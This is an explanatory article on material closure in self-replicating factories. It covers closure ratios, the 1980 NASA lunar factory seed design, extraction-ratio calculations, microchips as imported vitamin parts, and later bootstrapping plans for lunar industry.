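# How close automated industry is to making all of its own inputs: chips, power and robots

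## What closure means and how it is counted

Material closure is the ability of a bounded system of machines to make every part, material and tool that it needs to build and repair itself. The idea took shape around plans for factories on the Moon, where every imported kilogram must arrive by rocket, but it applies equally to a workshop, a chip plant or a whole country. Most of the vocabulary comes from a NASA study in the summer of 1980. In the study's proceedings, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) describe a thought experiment in which someone takes a factory apart, down to the last screw, and asks which pieces the factory could make again. The factory can fully copy itself only if it can make all of them.

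Most factories would score low on closure because they do not produce the equipment they are made of. A car plant, for example, makes cars using presses, welding robots and conveyors that it does not produce.

### Matter, energy, information

A factory needs more than parts, so Freitas and Gilbreath set three requirements. Matter closure means that the system can process materials in every way needed to build itself. A blacksmith who forges his own hammers and tongs but buys the leather for his bellows lacks it. Energy closure means that the system generates enough power in a form its machines can use. A household with plenty of firewood but no generator can stay warm but cannot run a washing machine. Information closure means that the system controls all of its own work. A lunar factory that operators steer from Earth lacks it.

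The requirements depend on one another. *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems* (von Tiesenhausen, 1982) describes a design in which a half-built copy draws power and instructions from the parent factory until its own equipment works. The parent therefore needs more of both than it uses itself.

The difficulty of information closure is disputed. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) offer computer viruses as proof that an artificial system can achieve it completely, since viruses copy themselves without anyone directing them. That conclusion seems hasty, because a virus copies its instructions on a computer that people built and power, and copying a file is a much smaller job than scheduling a foundry.

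A system that meets a requirement on paper may still make too few parts or make them too slowly. Freitas and Gilbreath use "qualitative closure" for whether the system can make every kind of part, "quantitative closure" for whether it can make enough of each, and "throughput closure" for whether it can make them fast enough. A gardener who wants to stop buying seed can have all three problems. Some of her tomatoes are hybrids whose seed does not breed true, so she cannot produce that kind of seed (qualitative). Her beans breed true, but she eats so many that too few are left to replant the bed (quantitative). Her leeks produce plenty of good seed, but only in their second summer, and she wants to sow next spring (throughput).

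*LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the NASA study (LMF stands for Lunar Manufacturing Facility), describes what it would take to prove that a factory passes all of these tests. The proof would need a list of every type and size of part in the factory, with the number of each, and a demonstration that the factory can make everything on the list within one year. The team guessed that this would take tens of thousands of working hours even for the simplest system. It did not attempt the analysis and argued instead from a general list of parts such as bolts, shafts and springs, so no closure figure for that factory is based on a count of its actual parts.

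### The ratios, and what they leave out

Two ratios express how far a system has got:

closure ratio = mass of inputs that the system makes itself ÷ mass of all inputs needed for one copy

Tukey ratio = mass of inputs from outside ÷ mass of all inputs needed for one copy

Measured by mass, closure and the Tukey ratio add up to one, so a fully closed system has a Tukey ratio of zero. Freitas and Gilbreath inverted the original Tukey ratio, so an older text may give the inverse. The Tukey ratio is often more useful than closure when closure is high, because a small rise in closure can then cut imports by a large fraction. For a 100-ton factory, a rise from 90% to 96% cuts the imports per copy from ten tons to four.

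Freitas and Gilbreath cite several early studies of manufacturing in space that put attainable closure at 90 to 96%, though for plants that did not have to copy themselves. The remaining 4 to 10% are called vitamin parts, which are small, indispensable items such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Freitas and Merkle explain the name by analogy with vitamin C, which humans have to get from food but most other vertebrates make themselves.

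The comparison also shows why a closure ratio does not measure independence. A person who gets 99.99% of a full diet but no vitamin C falls ill. Similarly, a factory that makes 96% of its own mass and has no chips can produce castings but not a working copy of itself. The last 4% also takes far more equipment than its mass suggests. Freitas and Merkle quote the engineer George Friedman, who pointed out that it takes many tons of equipment to make a few ounces of microchips. To stop importing chips, the factory would have to add all of that equipment and be able to make it too.

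The unit used to count closure matters as much as the ratio. For example, a hypothetical workshop might weigh 1,000 kg, contain 200 kinds of parts and be worth $100,000.

| Parts of the workshop | Mass (kg) | Kinds of part | Value ($) | Who makes them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames, plates and castings | 900 | 40 | 10,000 | the workshop |
| Shafts, gears and fasteners | 60 | 60 | 10,000 | the workshop |
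| Motors and cables | 30 | 20 | 15,000 | outside suppliers |
| Bearings and seals | 8 | 30 | 5,000 | outside suppliers |
| Electronics | 2 | 50 | 60,000 | outside suppliers |

The workshop makes 960 kg of its own 1,000 kg, so its closure is 96% by mass. It makes 100 of its 200 kinds of part, which is 50%, and its closure by value is 20%. All three figures are correct, so people can pick whichever supports their argument. Mass is the sensible measure for someone who pays for rocket freight. Counting kinds of part is better for someone who worries that suppliers might stop delivering, since a single missing kind can prevent the workshop from being copied. Value is the least stable measure because it changes with prices. If electronics became half as expensive, the workshop's closure by value would rise from 20% to 29% even though it made the same parts as before.

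The choice of system boundary, the line between the system and its outside suppliers, leaves even more room to change the score. Suppose the motors and cables come from a winding shop next door. Its equipment weighs 500 kg, adds 40 kinds of part to the list and is worth $20,000. Together, the two shops can make all of this equipment except 10 kg of bearings and electronics, which account for four kinds and $6,000. If the boundary is drawn around both shops, the score rises to 98.7% by mass (1,480 kg of 1,500 kg), 65% by kinds (156 of 240) and 41% by value ($49,000 of $120,000), even though neither shop has bought a tool or learnt a process. A neighbour that imported most of its own equipment could lower the score instead, but if the boundary keeps moving outwards, it eventually includes every supplier and the score reaches 100% by any unit.

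Friedman used this limiting case as an existence proof. He argued that the factories of the United States, taken together, can evidently produce more factories, "or where else did they come from?" American factories buy machinery abroad, however, so the proof strictly applies to the factories of the whole world, together with the people who work in them. With those corrections it seems sound, but it shows only that closure is possible at the size of the world economy, not how much smaller a closed system could be.

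Measuring closure also requires deciding where the supply chain begins. The mathematician John von Neumann, who did the first serious work on machines that reproduce, imagined a machine floating in a sea of spare parts, which it picked out and assembled into a copy of itself. He assumed the parts already existed. Freitas and Gilbreath take this to an absurd extreme with a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. This can be called reproduction, but the robot has made almost nothing.

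*Feasibility*, the engineering part of the NASA study, turns the same choice into a development programme. In Phase A a robot arm builds a duplicate of itself from ready-made parts and subassemblies, and the duplicate must then build another to show that the ability has passed on. Phase B adds other products. In Phase C the arm gets only metal bars, ingots and sheets, so the system must make its own parts and the machines that make them. In Phase D it gets ores and soil. The invented workshop is at Phase C at best. If it buys its metal as bars and ingots, its 96% counts only parts, and it imports practically all of its materials.

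### Whether the list of parts comes to an end

To eliminate an import, a designer adds a machine that makes it. Some of that machine's parts are new to the list, and these need more machines to make them. Freitas and Merkle compare the task to writing a sentence that correctly states how many of each letter it contains, where every correction changes the counts. One might well suspect that the process never stops.

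Whether it stops depends on one number. Let N be the number of kinds of part in the original design, and let r be the average number of new kinds, not yet on the list, that the making of each kind brings in. The N original kinds bring in Nr new ones, those bring in Nr² more, and so on:

total kinds = N + Nr + Nr² + Nr³ + … = N/(1 − r), if r is below one

If r is one or more, the sum has no limit and no finite system can close. Freitas and Gilbreath make this argument in words, but the formula makes it easier to see how much closure depends on r. A reasonable value to try for N is 1,000. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* estimates roughly a thousand kinds of parts for a 100-ton factory, assuming that a typical part weighs 0.1 kg and that the factory contains a thousand of each kind.

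With r = 0.5, the rounds run 1,000, 500, 250, 125 and so on, for a total of 2,000 kinds. That is double the original list, and ten rounds of additions reach nearly all of it. With r = 0.9, the rounds run 1,000, 900, 810, 729 and so on, for a total of 10,000 kinds, of which ten rounds of additions reach only about 6,900. With r = 0.99, the total is 100,000. A designer who estimated r at 0.9 when it was actually 0.99 would therefore underestimate the number of kinds the factory needs by a factor of ten.

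Nobody in this literature has measured r, and it is unlikely to be constant. It may well be high in the early rounds, because a machine for making bearings or circuits contains many things that the original design did not. It should fall later, since the hundredth machine uses bolts, motors and wire already on the list. The argument gives a condition for closure and a reason to standardise.

Ellery (2016) concludes in *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* that a lunar factory can reach closure only by using fewer materials, fewer kinds of part and fewer manufacturing processes. He also writes that the parts list grows exponentially with the number of unique parts. In the formula above, the list grows only in proportion to N, and the rapid growth comes from r being close to one. The advice is good either way, because a design that reuses the same few motors and fasteners everywhere lowers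 both N and r.

### The argument from finitely many machines

A more optimistic argument, which Freitas and Gilbreath take from *Self-replicating systems* (von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, 1980), does not need r. Taking apart every existing machine would yield a finite number of parts, many of them identical and most of them from common families such as shafts, motors and wiring. Making these parts would need fewer machine operations than there are parts, because some machines make several kinds. An even smaller number of machines could therefore make every part of every machine. The same goes for materials, since one process often yields several of them.

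The claim that there are fewer operations than parts is doubtful. A microchip is one part on the list, but Ellery counts around 30 different physical and chemical processes in the plant that makes it. The conclusion that the set is finite still holds, and it rules out an endless regress for the machines we already have.

Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro's argument starts from all existing machines and has no step that shrinks the set, so the finite set it arrives at may be as large as the world economy. Freitas and Gilbreath acknowledge that the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy" remains unknown. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* offers a little encouragement with its estimate that industry widely uses perhaps only 300 fundamentally distinct fabrication techniques. But one technique can require many different machines, and the estimate does not cover how much the machines weigh or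 how fast they work. The argument therefore supports at most qualitative closure.

### Closed, but not isolated

The term "closure" can be confused with thermodynamic isolation, in which a system exchanges neither matter nor energy with its surroundings. Heer, quoted by Freitas and Gilbreath, objected in 1980 that a truly isolated system could not replicate itself without breaking the laws of thermodynamics. Freitas and Merkle allow one exception, a system that carries its own stores of material and energy, which could presumably keep replicating until the stores ran out.

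The objection applies to isolated systems but not to closed factories, because a factory with full closure is still open in the thermodynamic sense. Turning rock into machinery takes a steady supply of energy and produces waste heat. The factory takes in ore and sunlight, releases slag and heat, and manages these flows itself. It uses nothing that another factory has already processed. Iron ore from its own pit and sunlight on panels it built are compatible with full closure, but a steel bar from a supplier or electricity from somebody else's grid is an import.

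## The NASA lunar factory study of 1980

The study that supplied most of the vocabulary above also contains a design for a factory on the Moon that would make every part of itself from lunar soil. Freitas and Merkle trace the idea to a NASA workshop in June 1979, where a working group calculated that 100 tons of machinery on the Moon would take 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells, but less than 20 years if it first made more machinery. Robert Frosch, who ran NASA at the time, publicised the idea in a speech that September and said the necessary development might take a decade or so.

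The summer study opened in June 1980 at the University of Santa Clara in California. Its leaders had informally decided to avoid the controversial subject of full self-replication, but Frosch joined the discussions in the third week and insisted that somebody examine it. Four participants, Rodger Cliff, Robert Freitas, Richard Laing and Georg von Tiesenhausen, then formed a team with about seven weeks left. NASA published their chapter, *Replicating systems concepts*, in 1982. By then Frosch had left, and the agency never funded the next step. The design is therefore largely the work of one summer, although three of the four had already published on self-replicating machines.

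### A seed of 100 tons

The team described two factories. The first builds complete copies of itself until there is a field of them. *Feasibility* puts its power demand in the gigawatt range, which would take tens of square kilometres of solar cells. The second grows outwards from a seed, an initial set of machines landed on the Moon. The team worked out the seed in much more detail, and the closure figures people quote from the study are mainly for it.

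The seed weighs 100 tons and unpacks into a disc 120 metres across. Robots dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the disc and carry it to a chemical sector, which extracts the elements. A fabrication sector turns these into parts, and an assembly sector puts the parts together into machines. Five paving robots melt soil with focused sunlight to make basalt slabs for the floor. A central computer, partly buried against radiation, runs the factory, and a canopy of solar cells three or four metres above the floor powers it. Freitas and Gilbreath give these estimates for a seed that makes 100 tons of its own components in a year:

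| Part of the seed | Mass (kg) | Power (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15,300–76,400 | 380–11,000 |
| Solar canopy | 22,000 | none |
| Fabrication, without chip-making | 137–20,400 | 0.3–345 |
| Paving robots | 12,000 | up to 10 |
| Assembly, storage, transport and repair | 6,083–7,150 | 56–76 |
| Mining robots | 4,400 | up to 10 |
| Central computer | 2,200 | 37 |
| Navigation transponders | 1,000 | not given |
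| Total | 63,100–145,600 | 470–11,500 |

The figure of 100 tons came before the design. Frosch had already used it in public, and it roughly matched what four Apollo missions could land. The team also found that the seed could not be much smaller, because the smallest practical acid plant for treating soil weighs about a ton and the design needs two of 1.25 tons each. The team then estimated the masses in the table and took the fact that 100 tons lay within the range as tentative evidence that the factory was feasible. This evidence is weak because the top of the range is more than twice the bottom. At 145.6 tons, the seed would need almost a year and a half to make its own mass.

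One working year in the team's growth table takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory stands idle through the two-week lunar night. The replication time, in which the seed produces its own mass in working machinery, is therefore two calendar years. One seed becomes 512 after ten working years, with the first spent unpacking and the number doubling in each of the other nine. The study's more dramatic forecast, an output of a million tons per year after ten years, also counts working years and assumes that every existing machine helps to build the next one.

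This growth depends on closure, because imports from Earth rise in proportion to the number of factories. At 99% closure, each copy would need only one ton of parts from Earth, but the 511 copies together would need 511 tons, about five times the mass of the original seed.

The nominal power figure is 1.7 MW. This is apparently the canopy's output, since the team credits a factory a thousand times larger with 2 GW of generating capacity. A canopy over the whole disc would cover about 11,300 square metres, so it would have to deliver 150 watts per square metre, or about 11% of the sunlight that reaches it when the Sun is overhead. That seems reasonable for silicon cells. Power demand is much less certain, because estimates for the chemical sector alone differ by a factor of almost 30. The team favoured the lower estimates because its process works with acids at low temperatures. If the highest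 estimate were right, the canopy would have to be nearly seven times as large.

### Eighteen elements

American industry uses 84 elements. *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, the study's appendix on the factory's chemistry, estimates that a lunar factory extracting all of them would take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself, because many are so rare in lunar soil. The team therefore looked for a much shorter list of elements that would still be enough.

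The study began with the elements needed for structures, ceramics, magnets and electronics. It then added the chemicals needed to extract those elements, checked what the new chemicals required, and repeated this until the list stopped growing. This is the converging list from the previous section, applied to materials instead of parts. The final list was iron, aluminium, magnesium, titanium, manganese, chromium, carbon, silicon, calcium, oxygen, phosphorus, boron, fluorine, nitrogen, hydrogen, sodium, chlorine and sulphur.

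The main extraction process shows how the plant could produce the materials on the list using only materials on the list. Hydrofluoric acid dissolves the soil and turns its metals into fluorides, which the plant separates and then reduces to pure metal with sodium. The sodium comes from sodium hydroxide, which in turn gets its sodium from roasting certain lunar minerals. The acid attacks ordinary vessels, but carbon steel forms a protective layer of iron fluoride, and both iron and carbon are already on the list.

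Closing the list sometimes meant accepting a worse process. Chemical plants on Earth use platinum to make nitric acid from ammonia. The list has no platinum, so the lunar factory would pass nitrogen and oxygen through an electric arc, a method from 1772 that converts at most 2.5% of the gas. The list has no copper either, so a laser would cut the factory's wires from thin aluminium sheet, and a machine would wrap them in spun basalt for insulation.

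The team said that it knew of no significant omissions, but there are a few gaps. The cutting laser uses helium, which is not among the 18 elements. This hardly matters, because lunar soil contains helium and the team planned to collect it. Purifying boron is more of a problem, because it requires a hot filament for the boron to settle on, and the team had not investigated what to make the filament from. It guessed that less than a kilogram would be enough. If none of the 18 elements worked, the filament would be a typical vitamin part. The team also could not specify how to extract boron, because nobody knew in what form it occurs on the Moon.

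### How much soil a copy needs

A list of elements establishes at most qualitative closure. To find out whether the factory can get enough of each, the team used the extraction ratio R, the kilograms of soil that the factory must process to obtain one kilogram of finished system. For a single element n, the ratio is

Rₙ = Oₙ ÷ (Eₙ × Iₙ)

Here Oₙ is element n's share of the finished system's mass, Iₙ is its share of the soil's mass, and Eₙ is the fraction of it that the plant recovers from the soil. One kilogram of soil yields Eₙ × Iₙ kilograms of the element, and one kilogram of the system needs Oₙ kilograms, so each kilogram of the system requires Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ) kilograms of soil.

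The team assumed that the plant would pass the same soil through all of the extraction steps in turn. The ratio for the whole system is then the largest Rₙ, since enough soil to supply the scarcest element also supplies enough of everything else. If every element needed its own batch of soil, the ratio would be the sum of all the Rₙ.

A factory may process less soil than that. Its closure in element n, written Cₙ, is then the mass of the element that it can supply per kilogram of system, up to the amount needed:

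Cₙ = Oₙ, if R is at least Rₙ

Cₙ = Oₙ × R/Rₙ, if R is less than Rₙ

Total closure C is the sum of all the Cₙ. The upper limit of Oₙ prevents a surplus of iron from making up for a shortage of something else.

Suppose a machine consists of 50% aluminium, 49% iron and 1% copper. The team's figures for soil from the lunar maria, the Moon's dark plains, are 6.8% aluminium, 13.2% iron and 14.4 parts per million of copper. It assumed a recovery of 93% for every element. The ratios are therefore:

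- aluminium: 0.50 ÷ (0.93 × 0.068) = 7.9
- iron: 0.49 ÷ (0.93 × 0.132) = 4.0
- copper: 0.01 ÷ (0.93 × 0.0000144) = 747

| Extraction ratio R | Soil for a 100-ton machine (tons) | Share of the copper obtained | Total closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 | 0.5% | 74.3% |
| 8 | 800 | 1.1% | 99.0% |
| 40 | 4,000 | 5.4% | 99.1% |
| 400 | 40,000 | 53.6% | 99.5% |
| 747 | 74,700 | 100% | 100% |

The factory reaches 99% closure with 800 tons of soil, but the last 1% takes another 73,900 tons. At R = 40, the factory needs 1,000 kg of copper and gets 54 kg, so it lacks about 95% of its copper even though its total closure is still about 99%. If the copper is for motor windings, the factory has enough for only one machine in nineteen. Like any closure ratio by mass, the formula can give a high total when the factory lacks most of a material it needs.

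The calculation appears both in the NASA proceedings and in a conference paper by Freitas and Zachary (1981). The team did not know exactly what a self-copying factory would consist of, so it tried three compositions:

| Composition | Elements | R for full closure | Soil for a 100-ton copy (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials used by US industry, 1972–1976 | 84 | 2,984 | 298,400 |
| "Demandite", an average of US non-fuel consumption in 1968 | 28 | 1,631 | 163,100 |
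| The team's estimate for the lunar factory | 18 | 45 | 4,500 |

In all three cases, closure passes 90% at an R between 2 and 14 because, as in the copper example, common elements make up most of the mass and rare ones account for most of the digging. Freitas and Zachary concluded that it may be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95% and import the rest, and that anyone who wants full closure should design the factory around the local soil.

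The first two compositions describe what a whole country consumes, including cars and kitchen appliances. A set of machine tools would probably need less variety, so these compositions are useful mainly as a warning about how demanding a long list of elements is. The claim that a lunar factory could close depends on the 45.

### From soil to plant

A high extraction ratio also makes the factory heavier, because processing more soil per year requires a larger chemical plant. *LMF Chemical Processing Sector* collects figures from earlier designs, several of which come to about 360,000 kg of plant for every kilogram of soil processed per second. At that rate, a factory that copies its 100 tons in a year needs about 1.1 tons of chemical plant for each unit of R. The plant would weigh 46 tons at an R of 40, and would take up the factory's entire 100 tons at an R of about 88.

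This agrees well with the team's judgement that full closure with a replication time of one year requires an R between about 10 and 100. Below 10, elements such as hydrogen, carbon, boron and chlorine become too scarce. Several earlier designs for lunar plants, mentioned in the appendix, had ratios of 1.1 to 1.7. They could extract only about half a dozen elements, and the team did not expect them to exceed 60 to 90% closure. Above 100, the factory cannot process its soil fast enough. With 84 elements and an R of 2,984, a factory consisting only of chemical plant would still need 34 years to copy itself, so it could fail on throughput even if it had qualitative and quantitative closure.

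### Nitrogen and hydrogen

For its detailed budget, the team chose a trial value of R = 40 as a compromise between earlier designs. By the team's formula, full closure requires R = 45, so the factory falls slightly short.

The missing element is probably nitrogen. The appendix gives 400 kg as the amount available for a 100-ton copy, or 0.4% of its mass. With 95.4 parts per million in the soil and 93% recovery, the formula gives an Rₙ of 45. But the 400 kg was the most the team expected to extract from 4,000 tons of soil, using a rounded abundance and ignoring losses. If the team used it in the formula as the amount needed, the 45 is just the trial value of 40 recalculated with more exact figures and does not independently confirm it.

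The real nitrogen requirement may be close to 400 kg. The ammonia and nitric acid in the team's budget contain about 380 kg of nitrogen. At 93% recovery, 4,000 tons of soil would yield about 355 kg, and slightly more soil would make up the difference. The assumed recovery rate is a bigger concern, because the team applied 93% to every element "for simplicity", including gases that the plant must bake out of the soil. If the plant recovered only half of the nitrogen, a requirement of 400 kg would raise R to 84 and the chemical plant's mass to about 96 tons.

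The team worried most about hydrogen, which its process uses in almost every step. At R = 40, a year's soil yields 200 kg of hydrogen. Water takes 39% of this, ammonia 27%, sulphuric acid 10% and five other chemicals a total of 19%. The remaining 5%, or 10 kg, must cover all the factory's leaks and spills for the year. The team wrote that closure may be possible if this allowance is adequate, and that a major leak could seriously endanger the system.

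The hydrogen allowance is very small. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* uses 483 kg of the factory's 700 kg of water to set plaster moulds for casting, and assumes that the factory recycles all of the plaster once a day. Ten kilograms of hydrogen corresponds to about 90 kg of water. Even if nothing else in the factory leaked, the moulds could lose only about 0.05% of their water per day, although robots pour molten aluminium into them and then break them up.

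The team said the factory could use less hydrogen, process more soil, look for soil richer in hydrogen, take longer to build each copy or import small amounts of hydrogen from Earth. Importing seems the most sensible option, because even the full 200 kg is only 0.2% of a copy's mass and hydrogen is easy to buy on Earth. The factory would then no longer be fully closed, but a bad seal would be much less likely to make it fail.

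### From elements to parts

All of the figures so far concern elements, so they show at best that the factory could obtain the right ingredients. A working motor would score the same as one melted into a lump. The formula is least informative about the parts that are hardest to make. A microchip scores nearly perfect closure because silicon makes up 20% of lunar soil, but making one takes some of the most demanding processes in industry. The 90% that the lunar factory reaches at a low R therefore cannot be compared with 90% for finished parts.

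The team had no similar calculation for parts, since it never listed the ones in its factory. It argued only that a few versatile processes could make every class of part on its general list, and it chose four:

- Plaster casting shapes most parts, mainly in aluminium.
- Vapour deposition builds up thin metal sheet for mirrors, solar cells and wire.
- Extrusion produces basalt fibre for insulation.
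- A laser cuts, welds and finishes whatever needs more accuracy.

The four processes are a reasonable selection for brackets, housings, beams and gears. They look less convincing for the gaskets, seals and hoses on the general list, because none of them obviously makes anything that is both flexible and airtight. Accuracy is another difficulty. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* gives the accuracy of small plaster castings as 0.1 mm and that of laser cutting as about 0.01 mm per centimetre. A good ball bearing needs balls that are round to within a thousandth of a millimetre or less, so the factory would have to use plain bushings everywhere or add a grinding process, with its own machines and parts.

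The team expected about a tenth of the parts to need the laser, so to achieve closure the factory must be able to make lasers too. One adviser suggested that a laser could finish the surfaces of its own mirrors, which would remove one obstacle. The team admitted that it had no satisfactory answer at the time to the rest of the problem. It also said that the laser was an illustration and that other tools might be better.

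The study's case that the factory could make parts fast enough depends on an assumed average of 0.1 kg per part, which gives the seed a million parts. A casting robot that prepares moulds for 100 parts at a time must then finish a batch every 52 minutes, or a part about every 30 seconds, all year round. The team regarded 0.1 kg as a cautious assumption, since the average part weighs about 0.5 kg in a car and 1 kg in an aircraft. That seems fair for mechanical parts, but a factory can meet its target in kilograms and still be short of one small part that is slow to make and that every machine needs.

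### The chip-making unit

Microchips are the most important item of this kind. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* leaves them out of its analysis and gives only a mass of 7,000 kg and a power demand of perhaps 20 kW for the equipment that would make them, citing a 1980 personal communication with no breakdown. The summary table for the seed gives 3,000 kg instead, in brackets. Neither mass can be included in the table's total for the fabrication sector, because the low end of that total is only 137 kg. The mass budget of the 100-ton seed therefore excludes the machines for making its own electronics.

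The budget's range is wide enough to fit another 7 tons. The larger problem is that nobody showed 7 tons would be enough. The team took its list of chip-making chemicals from a 1977 article, so the estimate is based on 1970s technology, which was far simpler than that of modern chip plants. Even for 1970s chips, the study leaves out important steps. Electronics-grade silicon may need to be up to 99.9999999% pure, and the team noted that it had not thoroughly investigated how to achieve this on the Moon.

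The number of chips would also be large. The team estimated the seed would need 272 billion bits of memory, mostly to store descriptions of its own parts and a site map made from orbit. The largest memory chips coming on to the market in 1980 held about 65,000 bits. Storing everything on such chips would take around four million per copy, four times the number of parts the team assumed for the entire factory. Magnetic storage would need fewer chips, but the factory would also have to make its motors, recording heads and other precise components.

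For full closure, the fabrication sector would also have to make the unit's furnaces, vacuum chambers, optics and instruments. The study does not examine whether plaster casting, vapour deposition, extrusion and a laser could produce this equipment. The claim of full closure is therefore a conjecture about the most difficult part of the factory, even if the calculation for the elements is correct.

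The team's claims were more modest than the design's reputation suggests. Freitas and Zachary call the seed a proof of principle and its numbers "only crude estimates". The full team concluded that complete closure is achievable in principle but that partial closure may be more practical in the near term. Importing chips would reduce closure by mass only slightly. The seed's central computer weighs 2.2 tons, so a factory that imported the whole computer and made everything else would still have a closure of almost 98%, though it would need a delivery from Earth for every copy.

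## Later designs for factories that import a few parts

The NASA team wanted a factory that makes everything. Most later designers let theirs import the parts that are hardest to make, usually electronics, and tried to keep the imports small. The range of 90 to 96% closure, which Freitas and Merkle repeat in their survey of self-replicating machines, is less reassuring than it looks, because of what the figure measured and what the missing few per cent add up to.

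### The origin of 90 to 96%

The range comes from early studies of plants that did not have to copy themselves. In their history of manufacturing in space, Freitas and Merkle describe the range as the share of "the required factory mass" that could come from the Moon. They add that the studies left out bootstrapping, or using a factory's output to enlarge the factory.

The studies were probably about products. One of them may well be *Lunar Resources Utilization for Space Construction*, which General Dynamics Convair prepared for NASA in 1979. According to a summary by the US National Space Society, it concluded that the Moon could supply 90% of the material for solar power satellites, and that using lunar material would pay off if more than 30 satellites were built.

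That 90% covers only the satellite, so it would stay the same even if all the furnaces and rolling mills used to make the satellite came from Earth. The 96% at the top of the range also seems to describe a product, since Friedman linked it to "the lunar solar cell example". If so, the range makes high closure plausible for panels and frames but is weak evidence that a factory could make 90% of its own machinery.

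Gerard O'Neill, the physicist known for his plans for space colonies, studied factories that make some of their own parts. Workshops at his Space Studies Institute between 1978 and 1980 produced preliminary estimates of 15 to 107 tons for the mass of such a factory, with a doubling time of 90 days. O'Neill saw no reason for a factory to make all of its own parts. He wrote in 1990 that many complex parts are light and therefore cheap to launch, so a lunar factory should copy only its heavy, repetitive components. He imagined a seed factory of less than 50 tons doubling seven times.

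Closure figures also change as later papers cite them. Metzger (2016), in *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, writes that the NASA study's 100 tons was for a factory with only 80% closure. This seems to conflict with the study, whose materials budget was meant to reach full closure.

### Imports when the factory multiplies

Suppose a 100-ton seed with 96% closure doubles ten times. It becomes 1,024 factories, of which 1,023 are copies, and each copy needs four tons from outside:

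0.04 × 1,023 × 100 tons = 4,092 tons

Other levels of closure give these totals, all in tons:

| Doublings | Mass of all copies | Imports at 90% | Imports at 96% | Imports at 99% | Imports at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 3,100 | 310 | 124 | 31 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 12,700 | 1,270 | 508 | 127 | 12.7 |
| 10 | 102,300 | 10,230 | 4,092 | 1,023 | 102 |
| 20 | 105 million | 10.5 million | 4.2 million | 1.05 million | 105,000 |

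Friedman argued that 96% closure would cut the material sent to the Moon by a factor of 25, which matches the table. Without local production, rockets would have to land all 102,300 tons of the copies, 25 times the 4,092 tons needed at 96% closure. The factor is the same for any number of doublings.

Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) consider total imports instead in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, which first appeared in a journal in 2013. Imports grow as fast as the industry, so within a few decades even the computer chips alone would become too expensive to launch.

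Both points are correct. Friedman's factor measures how much cheaper a given amount of lunar machinery becomes, so it works like a discount on rocket freight. Ellery makes a useful comparison with Skylon, a proposed spaceplane of a type that promised to cut launch costs by about 90%, or a factor of ten. A factory with 96% closure would therefore save about as much as a large improvement in rockets. Ellery's larger claim is that replication raises output exponentially, while cheaper launches only multiply it. That is fully true only if the factory needs no deliveries.

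Cutting the import share to a tenth postpones the problem by only about 3.3 doublings, because two to the power of 3.3 is roughly ten. At 96% closure, total imports exceed the mass of the original seed at the fifth doubling. At 99% this happens at the seventh, and at 99.9% at the tenth. With the NASA seed's replication time of two years, 3.3 doublings take less than seven years. With O'Neill's 90 days, they take ten months.

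The factory's owner can go on buying chips indefinitely if each copy produces something worth more to customers on Earth than its imports cost to launch. Metzger and colleagues assume a price of $10,000 per kilogram to low Earth orbit and four kilograms in orbit for every kilogram landed on the Moon. On those assumptions, launching each copy's four tons would cost $160 million, and the launches for all 1,023 copies would cost about $164 billion. If the factory sells nothing while it grows, somebody has to pay a launch bill that doubles every time the factory does.

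O'Neill's plan looks sensible by this test. Seven doublings from 50 tons at 96% closure would take about 250 tons of imports, a small amount for an industry meant to process 100,000 tons of lunar material a year. Imports are a bigger problem for plans with many more doublings. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) describes a factory that makes almost all of its parts and imports its most complicated machinery from Earth. After about 50 doublings, it has become a civilisation with 10¹⁹ tons of structures and machines. If one millionth of that mass came from Earth, imports would total ten trillion tons. Shubov expects imports to shrink in later stages, and they would have to shrink almost to nothing.

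Delivery capacity also limits growth, whatever the deliveries cost. If rockets can land 100 tons of parts a year, an industry with 96% closure can add at most 2,500 tons of machinery a year. Once it reaches that limit, it grows by the same amount each year instead of doubling.

Even an industry that has stopped growing needs imports, because machines wear out. If the 1,024 factories last ten years on average, replacing them takes about 410 tons of imported parts a year. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) applies this reasoning to power supplies. A settlement could make supports, shielding and eventually conductors locally, but its plans for replacing equipment must also cover the solar cells, converters and electronics that first came from Earth. The paper concludes that a settlement can still depend on imported components even when local material makes up most of the mass.

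### A lunar industry that starts out crude

Metzger and colleagues want imports to end before the industry becomes large. Their first machines cannot copy themselves, but would build a cruder set, which would then build a better one. Lunar industry would start at roughly the level of the 1700s and reach today's level in a few decades.

The first set weighs 7.7 tons and consists of five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and a two-ton power station. Operators on Earth steer the robots. The chemical plants use lunar polar ice, which contains hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen, so the scarcities that worried the NASA team matter much less.

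| Generation | What it can make | Where electronics come from | Weight compared with the first set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | Earth, in complete machines | 1 |
| 2.0 | The same, in larger amounts | Earth, as finished boxes | 2.5 |
| 2.5 | Also plastics, rubber and some chemicals | Earth, apart from crude components | 2.5 |
| 3.0 | Also circuit boards and more chemicals | 90% local, chips from Earth | 1.5 |
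| 4.0 | Also the machines for making chips | 95% local | 1 |
| 5.0 | Also chips and whole robots | 99% local | 1 |
| 6.0 | Everything | 100% local | 1 |

The early machines are heavy because poor alloys need thicker parts, and the extra weight raises closure. The electronics that the paper lists for the first set of machines add up to about 390 kg, or 5.1% of the total. A factory that copied this set and imported all of its electronics would have a closure of 95%, well within the old range. If worse steel made everything except the electronics 2.5 times as heavy, closure would rise to almost 98%. A factory at the level of the third generation, with 90% of its electronics made locally, would reach 99.7% and still import every chip. For the three robots, these figures count only the electronics as imports, although the early robots arrive complete.

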